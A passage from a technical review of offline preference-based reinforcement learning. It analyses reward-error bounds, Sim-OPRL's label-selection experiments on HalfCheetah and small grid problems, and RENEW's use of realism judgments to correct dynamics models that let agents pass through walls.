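Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the learned policy can fall below the behaviour policy. One part of the bound depends on the offline algorithm. The other comes from the reward and grows with the ratio

$$C = \left|\frac{\mathbb{E}_{d^{\hat\pi}}[r - \hat r]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[r - \hat r]}\right|$$

which compares the average reward error where the policy goes with the average error on the dataset. The learner affects this part only through the states and actions its policy visits. The theory therefore gives a model-based method a larger reward term only if its policy moves to places where the average error is larger.

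The ratio can be infinite even if the policy never leaves the data. Suppose the learned reward is 0.2 too high on half the dataset and 0.2 too low on the other half. The average error on the data is then zero, but a policy that stays in the first half has an average error of 0.2.

The proof also has a gap. It uses the fit to the preferences to bound the average reward error on the dataset. This isn't possible in general, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the preferences between segments of equal length. A corrected version might still be possible for tasks that never end early, where adding a constant doesn't change which policy is best.

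### Changing only the preference labels

*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* provides the clearest evidence that a model-based method can be sensitive to its reward. In it, Pace and colleagues ask which trajectories people should compare if only a few comparisons are possible. They train five dynamics models on the recorded transitions and five separate reward models on the preferences, then train the final policy in the learned dynamics. They subtract two penalties from each learned reward, one proportional to the disagreement between the reward models and the other to the disagreement between the dynamics models. MOPO's penalty has no separate term for the reward.

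They compared three ways of choosing the pairs. The first picks recorded trajectories at random, and the second picks the recorded pair on which the reward models disagree most. The third, their own method Sim-OPRL, finds the best policy for each reward model in the learned dynamics, with a penalty for uncertain dynamics. It then generates rollouts from these policies and picks the pair on which the reward models disagree most. A program with access to the true reward labeled all the pairs in place of people.

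After 30 answers, the policies for HalfCheetah had the following returns, on a scale from 0 to 100 and averaged over six runs:

| Dataset | Random recorded pairs | Most uncertain recorded pairs | Sim-OPRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| random | 17 | 47 | 49 |
| medium | 43 | 63 | 69 |
| medium-expert | 57 | 72 | 80 |

Each row uses the same recorded transitions, learning algorithm and number of labels, so differences within a row must come from the learned reward. On the random dataset, better-chosen labels raised the return by 32 points, far more than the uncertainty of 7 to 10 points in each figure. The gain was smaller on medium-expert data, as expected if the reward matters most where most of the recorded behaviour is bad.

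This experiment doesn't show that model-based methods need a more accurate reward than model-free ones, because Pace and colleagues ran all the methods, including the two that use recorded pairs, inside their own model-based algorithm. They also don't report reward errors for HalfCheetah, so the 32 points can't be matched to a known difference in reward accuracy. Neither this experiment nor LEASE tested a model-free and a model-based learner with the same faulty reward.

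### Why some labels are worth more than others

A small test problem from the same work shows why labels for generated rollouts can be useful. It has five states, one of which has a negative reward, and all the recorded trajectories pass through that state. When a person compares any two of them, the negative reward counts toward both totals, so the preference reveals little about it. Sim-OPRL can compare a trajectory that passes through the bad state with one that avoids it. Sim-OPRL needed 4 labels to come within 20 points of the best possible return, compared with about 30 for either method that used recorded pairs.

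Theory supports the same conclusion. If people label recorded trajectories, the bound on the lost return includes a factor for how well those trajectories cover the best policy, similar to the density ratio. If they instead label rollouts from plausible policies, this factor disappears from the reward part of the bound. A model-based method applies its reward model far from the data, but it can also collect labels there. Offline training can allow new labels from people even though it excludes new trials in the environment.

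An accurate reward model can't make up for poor dynamics, however. Let $\epsilon$ be the acceptable loss of return and $\epsilon_T$ the loss that would remain with the true reward, because of errors in the dynamics model. Pace and colleagues show that the number of labels needed grows in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{(\epsilon - \epsilon_T)^2}$$

If the acceptable loss is 20 points and dynamics errors cause 5, reward errors can cause up to 15. If dynamics errors cause 15, reward errors can cause only 5, which requires nine times as many labels. In the five-state problem, smaller datasets did make the dynamics model worse and increase the number of labels needed. Dynamics errors are therefore one reason a model-based method could require a more accurate reward. But a model-free method has errors that don't come from the reward too, so its reward errors must also cause less than 20 points of loss.

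Pace and colleagues also found that the most accurate models didn't necessarily lead to the best policy. In the five-state problem, the predicted dynamics and preferences were both most accurate when the data was varied, but the methods usually needed the fewest labels when the data came from a nearly optimal policy. The researchers measured accuracy over all possible transitions and over random trajectories, most of which a good policy would never take.

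Results from online training also support combining a learned reward with learned dynamics. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, plan with both models and ask people to compare trajectories that the planner considered. They report better policies than model-free preference learning, with significantly fewer steps in the environment. As planning improves, the trajectories increasingly contain behaviour that the reward model rates highly, so people soon see what it overrates and can correct the model. But the agent also keeps collecting real transitions, and the paper reports an advantage in the number of steps, not in tolerance of a wrong reward.

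### People judging impossible rollouts

A drawback of labeling generated rollouts is that they may be physically impossible. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives an example of two maze rollouts with the same start and goal. One takes seven steps along the corridors, while the other takes three because the dynamics model lets the agent pass through a wall. A person asked which rollout does the task better may choose the shorter one, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues argue that such answers reinforce model exploitation.

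How much harm this does depends on what the reward model learns from the person's choice. If the true reward is −1 per step, the two rollouts have returns of −3 and −7. The choice is then correct under this reward, and the Bradley-Terry model predicts it with 98% probability. A reward model that learns only that shorter paths are better is accurate, and the error is entirely in the dynamics model.

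A network could also fit the choice by giving a high reward to walking into the wall, because only the preferred rollout contains that action. In the real maze, an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is and can walk into it again at the next step, so the best policy under this reward might never reach the goal. This would be a genuine reward error, and it would also affect a model-free method that used the same reward model if the recorded data included collisions with walls. But model-free methods normally learn from comparisons of recorded segments, in which no agent passes through a wall.

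One of the test problems that Pace and colleagues used is a small grid with a reachable cell worth 10 and a cell worth 20 that obstacles make unreachable. Their simulated labeller compared rollouts only by reward, so it would have preferred one that reached the cell worth 20 by passing through the obstacles. Sim-OPRL still came within 20 points of the best possible return after 49 labels. Its penalty for uncertain dynamics probably helped, since the recorded data can't contain a successful move through an obstacle.

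Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose RENEW, a method that asks people which of two rollouts looks more realistic and uses the answers to train the dynamics model, not the reward model. In the Bradley-Terry formula, they replace each rollout's summed reward with the log probability that the dynamics model gives to its transitions. Training then raises the model's probability of the rollout people chose. RENEW starts its rollouts mostly from states where the dynamics models disagree.

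In mazes of ten by ten cells, the share of correctly predicted transitions rose from 87.6% to 97.2% after 1,600 labels, or to 93.2% when the starting states were chosen evenly. The labels came from a program that compared each rollout with the true dynamics, and people would make more mistakes. Learning the dynamics from scratch took about a million preferences to match what the model learned from 1,000 recorded transitions. These experiments measured the accuracy of predicted transitions, not the returns of policies, so the harm from rewarding a path through a wall is plausible but has not been measured.
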